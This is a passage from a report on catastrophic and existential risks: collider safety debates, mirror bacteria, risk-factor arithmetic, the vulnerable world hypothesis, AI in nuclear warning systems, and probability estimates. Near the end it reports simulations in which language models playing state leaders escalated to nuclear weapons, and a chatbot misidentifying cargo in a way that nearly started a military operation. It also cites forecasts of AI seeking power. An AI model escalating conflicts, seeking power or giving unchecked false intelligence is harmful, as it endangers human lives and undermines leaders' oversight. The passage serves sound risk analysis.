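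The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine near Geneva, revived concern about black holes. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that advances in string theory had undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's early reassurance. If space has hidden extra dimensions, gravity might be strong enough at tiny distances for the LHC to make microscopic black holes.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, responded with several arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. According to standard theory, a black hole made at the LHC would evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. If it didn't, it would often carry an electric charge, at least at first. Cosmic rays must already have made similar charged black holes, which would have stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. These two arguments don't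 cover black holes that are both stable and neutral, because those made by cosmic rays could pass straight through the Earth, while a slow one from the LHC might stay and start absorbing matter.

How fast the black hole grew would depend on the distance at which gravity changes from its extra-dimensional form to its ordinary one. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer than the remaining life of the solar system to grow dangerously large. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, such black holes would also form when cosmic rays struck white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. They would then consume those stars in much less than a billion years, but astronomers observe many that are at least that old. The two ranges overlap, so no distance leaves the Earth in danger. Giddings and Mangano reached this conclusion by assuming the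 fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a star.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) accepted this reasoning and found no basis for concern. Kent had wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join such debates, and Mangano worked at CERN, which built the LHC. That is a fair criticism of the process, but it doesn't identify an error in the physics. For both colliders, people could describe a route to catastrophe, but it depended on several assumptions that physicists had good reason to think false.

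### When the safety argument might be wrong

Good reasons can still contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, which the *Journal of Risk Research* published in 2010, worked out how much that matters. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. An expert who calculates a tiny risk has calculated P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The public wants to know P(X), the probability of catastrophe overall:

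P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Then:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001001

The overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so a lower calculated probability would barely reduce it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that Mangano spoke of black-hole probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. If we replace one in a billion with that number in the formula, the overall risk is still about one in a million.

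A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals give. They counted around 30 steps in the main strangelet calculation, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. Serious mistakes also happen when experts know the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had neglected how one form of lithium would behave. The yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

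Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the RHIC review in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because even in a universe where planets often blew up, every observer would be living on one that hadn't. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

The formula's weakness is that its result depends heavily on P(X|not A), which is usually a guess. If we take it to be one in a billion instead of one in 1,000, the overall risk stays at one in a billion, whatever the chance of a flaw in the argument. A flaw in a safety argument removes a reason for confidence, but it doesn't create a way for the catastrophe to happen. Jaffe and colleagues similarly argued that the assumptions critics used to undermine the evidence from the Moon would not make dangerous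 strangelets any easier to produce.

Ord and colleagues were more cautious. They calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it "overly bold" to assume this without further argument. But many physicists would probably put that chance far below 0.15%, because a disaster would require so many unlikely things. We can't tell from the formula who is right.

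A safety case is much stronger when it rests on several independent arguments, because a catastrophe then requires all of them to fail. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for building their case this way. It also helps to have a second team repeat the calculation and another group assigned to look for flaws in it.

### Mirror life

Mirror life may be dangerous because, unlike the collisions in particle colliders, it would have no counterpart in nature. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, and all known organisms use the same set, with left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed DNA. Chemists can already make individual molecules in the opposite form, and some of these may be useful as drugs because the body's enzymes are slow to break them down. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such molecules, and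 nobody has yet built one.

In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should. Some of the authors of that article, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues' *Confronting risks of mirror life*, had previously regarded mirror organisms as a long-term research goal, and changed their minds after examining the dangers. The route they feared goes roughly like this:

1. A laboratory builds a hardy mirror bacterium, which escapes or which someone releases.
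2. The bacterium finds enough food to grow. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that it would start at a disadvantage, because it could use fewer of the available nutrients. Some simple ones, such as glycerol, have no handedness, so it might still survive.
3. It infects people, animals or plants, and their immune systems fail to respond properly. Immune defences recognise microbes largely by molecular shape, and Katarzyna Adamala, one of the authors, compared the problem in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* to fitting a left glove on a right hand.
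4. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria can't attack it effectively, so it spreads through soil and water.
5. Fatal infections continue wherever it has spread, and vulnerable species die out.

The group's 299-page technical report considered making mirror-image viruses to attack the bacteria. In a passage Hanks quotes in The Debrief, the report says this might reduce the bacterial population but had "little realistic prospect" of preventing large and irreversible harm.

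Much of the evidence for the early steps comes from experiments on mirror molecules, and it is uncertain how far the results apply to a whole living cell. The same handedness that hides a bacterium from the immune system might also prevent it from causing disease, since many microbes attach to or enter host cells using molecules that must fit the host's. *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), on the Russian-language site kz24.news, reports that British scientific advisers have raised this possibility. Michael Kay, a biochemist in the 2024 group, said in a public statement reported by IFLScience that there was not enough information for "a definitive estimate" of the risk.

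The safety argument that did most to reassure people about colliders doesn't apply to mirror bacteria. Cosmic rays had struck the Moon for billions of years, causing collisions similar to those in a collider, so the Moon's survival was evidence about the danger from strangelets. Mirror bacteria "could never emerge by evolution", as one author of the technical report told The Scientist, so their absence from nature tells us almost nothing about what they would do if someone made them.

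Scientists still think the danger is some way off. The 2024 group wrote that the ability to make mirror bacteria was "at least a decade away". In 2025 The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* estimated that it would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. The estimates have hardly changed since, but the discussion has moved towards prevention. Kz24.news reported that the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned in 2026 that self-replicating mirror cells might spread past natural barriers with potentially catastrophic results, and that specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the problem.

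On 31 July 2026 the American research organisation RAND published *Mirror Life* (2026), a strategy for stopping anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. It rejects the usual approach of watching a technology develop and dealing with harms as they appear. Once one laboratory had a working organism, the knowledge of how to reproduce it could spread quickly, and containment might become impossible. On the same day Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out how they would respond.

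The route to catastrophe is more credible for mirror life than for atmospheric ignition or killer strangelets. It doesn't depend on unknown physics, and biologists have not identified a step that looks impossible. It is still uncertain whether a mirror bacterium could find enough food and infect enough hosts. If it did poorly at either, it could be a local nuisance or harmless instead of a global catastrophe. Biologists can investigate parts of both questions without building the bacterium, for example by studying how ordinary bacteria grow on food that has no handedness.

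### Who has to prove what

If nobody can test the whole route safely, somebody has to act on incomplete evidence. In *Burdens of Proof*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the arms-control scholar John Steinbruner (2007) wrote that great dangers are easy to imagine but "usually cannot be demonstrated in convincing detail until they actually occur". Trying to prevent every imaginable disaster would be overwhelming, so governments put the burden of proof on whoever wants a demanding preventive effort, and that person usually can't meet it. Steinbruner thought that most of what governments call preventing catastrophe is, in practice, preparation for the kinds of emergency they have already seen.

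Steinbruner was describing this rule more than defending it. He wanted international oversight of the most consequential biological research, and argued that researchers, however competent or honourable, should not decide on their own to do work that might endanger an appreciable fraction of humanity.

The precautionary view puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead with a technology. Adamala and colleagues apply this view to mirror bacteria, arguing that no one should make them unless compelling evidence emerges that they would be safe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends a related principle, that the larger a possible catastrophe is, the less evidence people need before they must take it seriously. It compares the warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

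Such a principle might forbid almost anything, because anyone could describe a disaster so enormous that even a minuscule chance of it would outweigh every benefit. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that people who warn about AI claim probabilities that are "very far from tiny". That may be true of AI, but it leaves open how to treat a claimed risk that really is tiny.

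Ord and colleagues have a better answer, which is to ask whether anyone can describe a specific route to catastrophe. We can't prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but with no account of how it would, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, and the two imaginary risks cancel out. A specific mechanism gives us a reason to think that one choice is more dangerous than the other. This is a modest test, and the strangelet scenario met it before physicists examined the mechanism and found it unconvincing.

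Requiring strict proof of either danger or safety doesn't work well. Critics who had to prove that mirror life is dangerous would have to wait for the first mirror bacterium, which is when RAND expects prevention to fail. A laboratory that had to refute every conceivable hypothesis before switching on a collider could never switch it on, as Dar and his colleagues recognised. It makes more sense to demand more evidence for precautions that require greater sacrifice. A describable mechanism is enough to justify a few months of scrutiny by sceptical physicists, but abandoning a finished collider should require a mechanism that survives that scrutiny.

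By that standard, the case for not building mirror bacteria is strong even though the danger is unproven. None exist yet, so nobody would have to give them up, and chemists could still make individual mirror molecules for medicine. The difficulty is deciding which research to restrict and which only to monitor, and RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to do this. It would help to do what Kent proposed for physics and agree on an acceptable level of risk well before anyone is ready to run the experiment, while the people making the judgement still have little to lose by saying no.

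## Three ways a technology can raise the total danger

A technology with a credible route to catastrophe meets the third condition only if it adds to the danger the world already faces. It can open a new route, as building the first mirror bacterium would. It can also let more people take an existing route. If someone sold kits for making atomic bombs in a garage, thousands of people could set one off instead of a few governments, even if the bombs were no more powerful than before. And a technology that could never cause a catastrophe by itself can raise the risk of one that is already possible, as an unreliable missile-warning system does for nuclear war.

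Ord calls something that works in this indirect way an existential risk factor. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) gives his definition as a situation, state of affairs or event that may not be an existential risk itself, but that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers. The fighting might not threaten humanity's future, but it could push the countries involved to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to fund the development of worse ones. The idea also applies to catastrophes from which people would recover.

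A risk factor can make a disaster worse without changing the chance that it happens. If every country came to distribute its food through one computer network, more people would starve after a nuclear war that destroyed the network, even though the war would be no more likely.

### Equal totals from different causes

To compare the three ways, suppose the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe is 0.5% a year, all from nuclear war.

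A new technology then adds an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. The world gets through the year safely only if it avoids both dangers, so the total chance of catastrophe is 1 − (0.995 × 0.999), or about 0.6%.

Now suppose the technology can't cause a catastrophe itself but makes nuclear war a fifth more likely. The chance of nuclear war rises from 0.5% to 0.6%, so the total is again 0.6%.

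Finally, suppose the technology gives a thousand people or groups the means to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in any year. Even though hardly any of them will ever try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1% a year, twice the danger from nuclear war.

| Case | Total chance per year | Chance over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war alone | 0.5% | 39% |
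| Plus a new independent danger of 0.1% | 0.6% | 45% |
| Nuclear war becomes a fifth more likely | 0.6% | 45% |
| Plus a thousand actors at 1 in 100,000 each | 1.5% | 78% |

The calculation for the thousand actors assumes that they decide independently. If they were all tempted at the same moments, such as during a war, most years would be safer than the table suggests and a few would be much more dangerous.

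Someone compiling a risk indicator would probably list the independent danger separately, but mention the technology that makes nuclear war more likely only under nuclear war, if at all. Most lists sort dangers by what would directly kill people. This looks arbitrary here, since each technology adds a tenth of a percentage point to the total danger.

Sorting dangers by cause of death is useful to people deciding which weapons to dismantle, because the two dangers respond differently to remedies. If governments abolished nuclear weapons, the independent danger of 0.1% would remain, but a technology that only made nuclear war likelier would no longer add any danger. If they halved the underlying chance of nuclear war, that technology would add 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.1. But a list sorted this way is a poor guide to how much a technology matters, especially if the technology makes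 several dangers slightly worse, because it would be mentioned under those dangers without being listed as one itself.

The opposite mistake is to count a risk factor and its effect separately. Suppose an analyst estimates the risk of nuclear war at 0.6% a year, including wars that AI would help start. The analyst then lists AI at 0.1%, because it might help start a nuclear war, and adds the two to get 0.7%. The correct total is 0.6%, because that estimate already includes the wars AI would help start.

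Published lists of threats can lead readers to count the same risk twice. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a *Lancet* study that names both dangers as threats to humanity this century. A nuclear war that somebody provokes by using AI could go under either heading, so anyone adding up the risks needs a rule for choosing one.

A better measure of a technology's contribution is how far the total danger would fall without it. In the analyst's example, the total would fall by 0.1 percentage points without AI and by 0.6 without nuclear weapons. Both figures are correct, but they add up to more than the total because removing either technology would prevent the wars that require both.

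### When more people can do it

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (*Global Policy*, 2019), Bostrom analysed the danger of wider access. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thought humanity had avoided drawing one largely through luck.

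Under Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments have limited means of preventing crime, the world has limited means of governing itself, and people have very diverse motives. Bostrom defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (1.2 billion people out of eight billion) or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He left open whether the hypothesis is true.

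Bostrom sorted the possible black balls into four types:

| Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden danger, and its users cause a catastrophe by accident |
| 1, "easy nukes" | Small groups gain the power to cause mass destruction |
| 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful actors could devastate civilisation, and each has a reason to strike first |
| 2b, "worse global warming" | Very many actors each do slight damage, and the total is devastating |

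An atomic bomb that ignited the atmosphere would have been a type 0 technology and a new route to catastrophe. Type 1 technologies give more people the means to cause a catastrophe. Type 2a technologies can make an existing danger more likely by rewarding whoever strikes first, which gives the owners of old weapons a new reason to use them. Type 2b is harder to match to one of these three ways because nobody involved does anything that looks like causing a catastrophe.

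In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Making an atomic bomb happens to be difficult, but physicists couldn't have known that before they understood chain reactions. He argued that human character varies so much that, if it were this easy, a small fraction of people would set off an explosion, however immoral or self-defeating it was.

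If that fraction were one in a million, there would be 8,000 such people in the world. If each of them killed 100,000 others, the toll would be 800 million, or a tenth of humanity, which is still short of Bostrom's 15%. So even nuclear weapons that were easy to make would devastate civilisation only if thousands of people used them. But a single release of a contagious disease could be enough. The invented example of a thousand actors, in which one success is a catastrophe, therefore fits engineered diseases better than bombs.

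The need for scarce isotopes and conspicuous facilities limits the spread of nuclear weapons, as Bostrom noted in 2002. In a 2007 *Bulletin* essay, Steinbruner wrote that in biotechnology, by contrast, knowledge matters more than access to materials or equipment. Researchers worldwide were publishing more than a million articles on the subject each year, while national regulators focused mostly on keeping dangerous microbes inside particular buildings.

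The isotopes are a weaker barrier than this contrast suggests, as Steinbruner's own figures show. Governments held at least 1,800 tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, in principle enough for more than 150,000 weapons. They did not give one another detailed accounts of this material, and the American estimate of the world's warheads had a margin of error of 5,000. An error that size mattered little for deterrence between superpowers with thousands of weapons each, but it matters a great deal for preventing terrorism, because a thief who obtained the material would have got past the hardest step.

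Knowledge is also a stronger barrier than the contrast suggests, because much of what a biologist knows is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and can't fully write it down. Examples include keeping a culture alive and recognising that it has gone wrong. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a strong wish to kill. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but they used a harmless strain meant for animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Even if someone did make a dangerous microbe, vaccines, drugs, masks and quarantine could help protect people, and these defences have no good equivalent against a nuclear explosion.

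The need for tacit skill reduces the number of capable actors. If only ten of the thousand could do it, they would add 0.01% a year instead of 1%. Defences reduce the chance that an attempt becomes a catastrophe. But less skill may be needed over time, because suppliers keep turning laboratory skills into products that anyone can buy, and AI systems might teach some of the rest. Defences improve too, but often too slowly to protect the first victims. Drug companies had COVID-19 vaccines ready within a year of learning the virus's genetic sequence, and millions of people still died. Tacit skill and defences are therefore good reasons to doubt that biology already resembles "easy nukes", but weaker reasons to think it never will.

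Bostrom's remedies are at least as controversial as the hypothesis. He suggested delaying dangerous technologies, speeding up protective ones, and strengthening global governance. He also argued that preventing destruction might, in extreme cases, require mass surveillance. The journalist Kelsey Piper replied that universal surveillance would not stop governments from enforcing laws selectively or criminalising legitimate conduct. The economist Robin Hanson worried that stronger global governance could create a single point of failure. These remedies could also be a risk factor for another danger, because a world government able to watch everyone would be well placed to become the permanent dictatorship that Greaves counts among existential catastrophes.

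### AI in nuclear command and warning

A nuclear state needs a way to detect an attack, tell its leaders and carry their orders to the forces. The American system for this, called nuclear command, control and communications, has relied on computers for decades. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that American early-warning systems already partly automate the detection and tracking of possible missile launches, and that the government is now modernising them. AI could improve how these systems process information, verify it and present it to people.

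Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin, a security scholar, argue that current AI systems could also help to start a nuclear war (*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, *Bulletin*, 2 October 2026). They describe three ways this could happen: AI could amplify the blind spots in human thinking, speed up spirals of escalation, or flood leaders with information during a crisis. None of these requires people to lose control of AI, or even to give it access to a weapon. AI would be a risk factor, and the catastrophe would still be a nuclear war that people had chosen to fight.

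The evidence is strongest for the blind spots. Slovic and Lin (2020) argued that fast, intuitive reactions, which served our ancestors well, may be the worst way to make decisions about nuclear weapons. Quist's *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions* describes two of the mechanisms in that work. One is psychic numbing, in which people feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. The other is the prominence effect, in which people favor the consideration that is easiest to defend, such as national security, and neglect the others.

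*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) tested such biases in survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. Psychic numbing and related effects increased support for nuclear strikes, particularly among people with strongly punitive attitudes. Even people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the projected deaths of American troops rose. The participants answered questions about hypothetical wars, and a president with military advisers might decide differently. The experiments also measured only human bias, not whether AI would amplify it. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, gives a plausible account of how it could, in which AI returns leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis".

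The best-known evidence on escalation comes from simulated crises run by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Jacobs reports in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that Payne had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival states. The models could choose actions ranging from diplomacy to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. When one model did so, its opponent backed down only 18% of the time.

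The 95% figure counts games in which AI chose nuclear weapons at least once. The models made decisions over 329 turns, so some headlines were wrong to claim that AI chooses nuclear weapons 95% of the time. Jacobs also reports unintended escalation in 86% of the games. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne's simulation inserted accidents. These accidents only made actions more aggressive, and they began only after a game had reached the nuclear level. The study is decent evidence that these models lacked a strong nuclear taboo in a game, but poor evidence about how often a real crisis would escalate. Payne himself doubts that any state will soon give AI direct control of nuclear weapons.

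The third mechanism is a flood of information, which is dangerous partly because no one has time to check it. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, stressed that people generally can't understand how a machine-learning system works internally, so they have to infer its reasoning. Such a system finds statistical patterns in its training data, so bad data leads to bad results. Nuclear crises are rare, so there is very little good data. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely for nuclear decisions.

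An incident in the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, shows how this sort of error can spread. Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* recounts it from a CNN investigation. An American special operations analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding in the usual format for intelligence reports. One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". Aircraft had taken off and an armed boarding party was getting ready when an official checked the claim more carefully and caught the mistake.

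Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology world overlooks this danger because it is preoccupied with imaginary doomsdays. But the Japanese magazine Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた* ("The US–China race for AI supremacy carried a risk of military conflict") points out that human oversight worked, since an official checked the intelligence before anyone acted on it. Nuclear war would also have required the Americans to board the ship, China to respond with force, and the fighting to escalate. The incident shows that a chatbot's error can come close to causing a military operation, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often human checks would fail.

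AI could also make war more likely without making any errors. In a 2018 World Economic Forum article, the researcher Edward Geist and others considered a system that combined drone feeds, satellite data and social media posts into a complete picture of an enemy's weapons. The enemy might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that a first strike could destroy its nuclear forces before it could use them, and take drastic steps to avoid that. This is close to Bostrom's "safe first strike".

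AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that people will stay in charge of nuclear decisions. An AI system fit to make them would have to resist an enemy's attempts to feed it false data, which engineers have found very hard to achieve. American law calls for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, and in late 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch. More fundamentally, political leaders do not give away the most important decision of their lives. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none that concerned nuclear decisions.

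This is a convincing reply to the fear that a government will let a machine launch its missiles. It is much less of a reply to Slovic and Lin, who don't assume that anyone will. AI Frontiers in fact agrees that AI is making nuclear war more likely, through arms races, miscalculation and speed. One of its examples is the hypersonic glide weapon, which uses AI to manoeuvre around sensors and could cut the time for a decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than 10. (Missiles fired from submarines close to the coast have posed a similar problem since the Cold War, so AI deserves only part of the blame.)

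The remaining disagreement is about influence. AI Frontiers argues that leaders would never blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. In the case of the Chinese ship, however, the chatbot's mistake reached other people as an ordinary intelligence report, so nobody had to knowingly defer to a machine. Even a leader who distrusts AI can't discount its advice without knowing that it came from AI. The agreement between Biden and Xi doesn't prevent this, because it covers the authority to launch, not the analysis that leaders read beforehand.

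People who want a human in the loop usually have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, doubts that having such a person is enough. Suppose, as another invented example, that a warning system produces one serious false alarm every ten years, and the officers on duty catch 95% of them. If every alarm they miss leads to war, the chance of an accidental war is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5% a year. A new AI system then cuts the false alarms to one every twenty years. If the officers stay as sceptical as before, the chance of war falls to 0.25% a year. But if they come to trust the system and catch only 88% of its false alarms, the chance rises to 0.05 × 0.12, or 0.6% a year, even though the new system is more accurate and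 a person still makes every decision.

AI in nuclear warning systems could raise or lower the total danger, and nobody has shown which it will do. Halving the number of false alarms, for example, reduces the danger only if the share that officers mistake for real attacks less than doubles. Militaries could test this by inserting false alarms into exercises, with and without AI, and counting how many the officers reject.

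## How likely and how soon

No nuclear war or AI disaster has killed a tenth of humanity, so nobody can calculate the likelihood of one from past cases. Estimates of likelihood, the fourth condition, come from partial evidence and people's opinions, and for AI and nanotechnology almost entirely from opinions.

### Where the probabilities come from

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the chance of existential disasters. They graded each method on its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, its usefulness for policy, and how easily a small research group could apply it. Every method scored low on at least one of these four criteria.

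The simplest method is to extrapolate from history. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, reports that participants in its large 2022 forecasting tournament tried this for nuclear war. Most started from a base rate of zero, because no nuclear attack had killed a tenth of humanity in the 77 years since 1945. Others counted any hostile use of nuclear weapons, which gives one or two events in 77 years (depending on whether Hiroshima and Nagasaki count separately), a rate of 1.3% or 2.6% a year.

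Some of those who based their estimates on the absence of nuclear war since 1945 used the "rule of three". If something hasn't happened in *n* years, we can be about 95% confident that its yearly chance is below 3/*n*. For 77 years, that limit is 3.9% a year. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear war in the next 77 years would be about 95%, so the record since 1945 rules out very little. Near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis add some information, but only after somebody has judged how close each one came to war.

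Another method is to break the catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. A fault tree does this with "and" and "or" gates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accidental nuclear war can start in two ways. In the first, a serious false alarm occurs (10% a year), *and* the officers on duty believe it (5%), *and* a leader orders a launch before anyone corrects the mistake (10%). Multiplying these gives 0.05% a year. In the second, a commander launches without authority (0.01% a year). Either could start the war, so adding the two gives a total of about 0.06% a year. The tree also helps people choose remedies, since halving any number in the first branch halves the risk from that branch.

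The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful. Suppose one year in ten is a crisis year, in which the three chances rise to 40%, 20% and 40%, while in calm years they are low enough to keep the averages at 10%, 5% and 10%. The first branch comes to about 0.33% a year instead of 0.05%. Bayesian networks, a more elaborate version of the fault tree, can model this dependence, but Beard and his co-authors found that nobody had yet used one to study existential risk directly.

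For AI, even the individual steps are matters of opinion. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, cites a series of estimates by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build AI systems capable of advanced planning by 2070, 80% that they would have strong incentives to do so, 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and 65% that some would then seek power in ways that did enormous damage. The product is about 14%. Further steps reduced his estimate of an existential catastrophe to 5%, though he later raised it to more than 10%. Listing the steps helps critics identify which ones they dispute, but it doesn't provide evidence for any of them.

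Many published figures have no such structure. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the existential risk over the next hundred years: 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, and 1 in 6 in total. He meant these figures to indicate the right order of magnitude and warned readers not to treat them as precise or objective. Beard and colleagues rated individual judgements like these very low for handling uncertainty but high for ease of use, and their ease of use probably explains their popularity.

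Surveys pool many such judgements. If people's errors are independent, they tend to cancel out, and the median improves as the group grows. But people who attend the same conferences and read the same books tend to make the same errors, and a larger survey doesn't remove those. Beard and his co-authors found that all the AI estimates they reviewed relied at least partly on subjective opinion. They wanted researchers to make more use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons, and then answer again.

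Online forecasting sites also pool opinions, and they reward accuracy. Metaculus, for example, gives users points for good forecasts. But no one would be left to receive points for correctly predicting human extinction, so the site has to ask users to answer that question in good faith.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied to the review in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). He said that the methods that gave the best results were generally the hardest to use, so a quick estimate is usually a poor one. The three reviewers, Beard, Rowe and Fox, accepted this in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020) but thought that researchers could easily improve both the quality of the results and the ease of use.

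Baum also separated two probabilities that people often merge: the chance that an event such as a nuclear war happens (P₁), and the chance that, if it does, it is bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe (P₂). The risk is P₁ × P₂. Historians and military analysts know something about P₁ for nuclear war. P₂ depends on soot, harvests and how well survivors would cope. These are largely different subjects from theirs, so one expert is unlikely to be a good judge of both probabilities.

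### The figures compared

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is the oldest survey found for this report and the only one that covers all three dangers. Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants at a conference in Oxford for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. They called the survey informal and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They didn't report how many people answered, and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. If so, the published medians are too high.

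The median chance of extinction was 5% for nanotechnology weapons but 4% for all wars. These figures look inconsistent, since people would presumably use such weapons mostly in wars. Respondents probably answered each question separately, without comparing their answers.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was much more careful. It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of short-range predictions). Participants had to defend their forecasts in writing. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" included any fall in the population to below 5,000.

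The Forecasting Research Institute later studied the two dangers separately. It brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, and it worked with the Open Nuclear Network to survey nuclear experts. Pax Sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* summarizes the survey results, including the experts' estimate of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, defined as at least 10 million deaths.

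| Estimate | Respondents | Horizon | Outcome | Nuclear war | AI | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Conference participants | 2100 | At least 1 billion dead | 10% | 5% | Weapons 10%, accident 1% |
| Same survey | Same | 2100 | Extinction | 1% | 5% | Weapons 5%, accident 0.5% |
| Ord, 2020 | One author | About 2120 | Existential catastrophe | 0.1% | 10% | No separate figure |
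| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | 2100 | Over 10% of humanity dead | 4% | 2.13% | Not asked |
| Tournament, 2022 | 13 nuclear experts, 30 AI experts | 2100 | Over 10% of humanity dead | 8% | 12% | Not asked |
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | 2100 | Extinction | 0.074% | 0.38% | Not asked |
| Tournament, 2022 | 13 nuclear experts, 29 AI experts | 2100 | Extinction | 0.55% | 3% | Not asked |
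| Metaculus, as Hadshar quoted it in 2023 | Users of the site | 2100 | Over 10% of humanity dead | No figure quoted | 3.99% | No figure quoted |
| Same | Same | 2100 | Extinction | No figure quoted | 1.9% | No figure quoted |
| AI project, 2024 | "Concerned" participants | 2100 | Existential catastrophe | Not asked | 20% | Not asked |
| Same | "Sceptical" participants | 2100 | Existential catastrophe | Not asked | 0.12% | Not asked |
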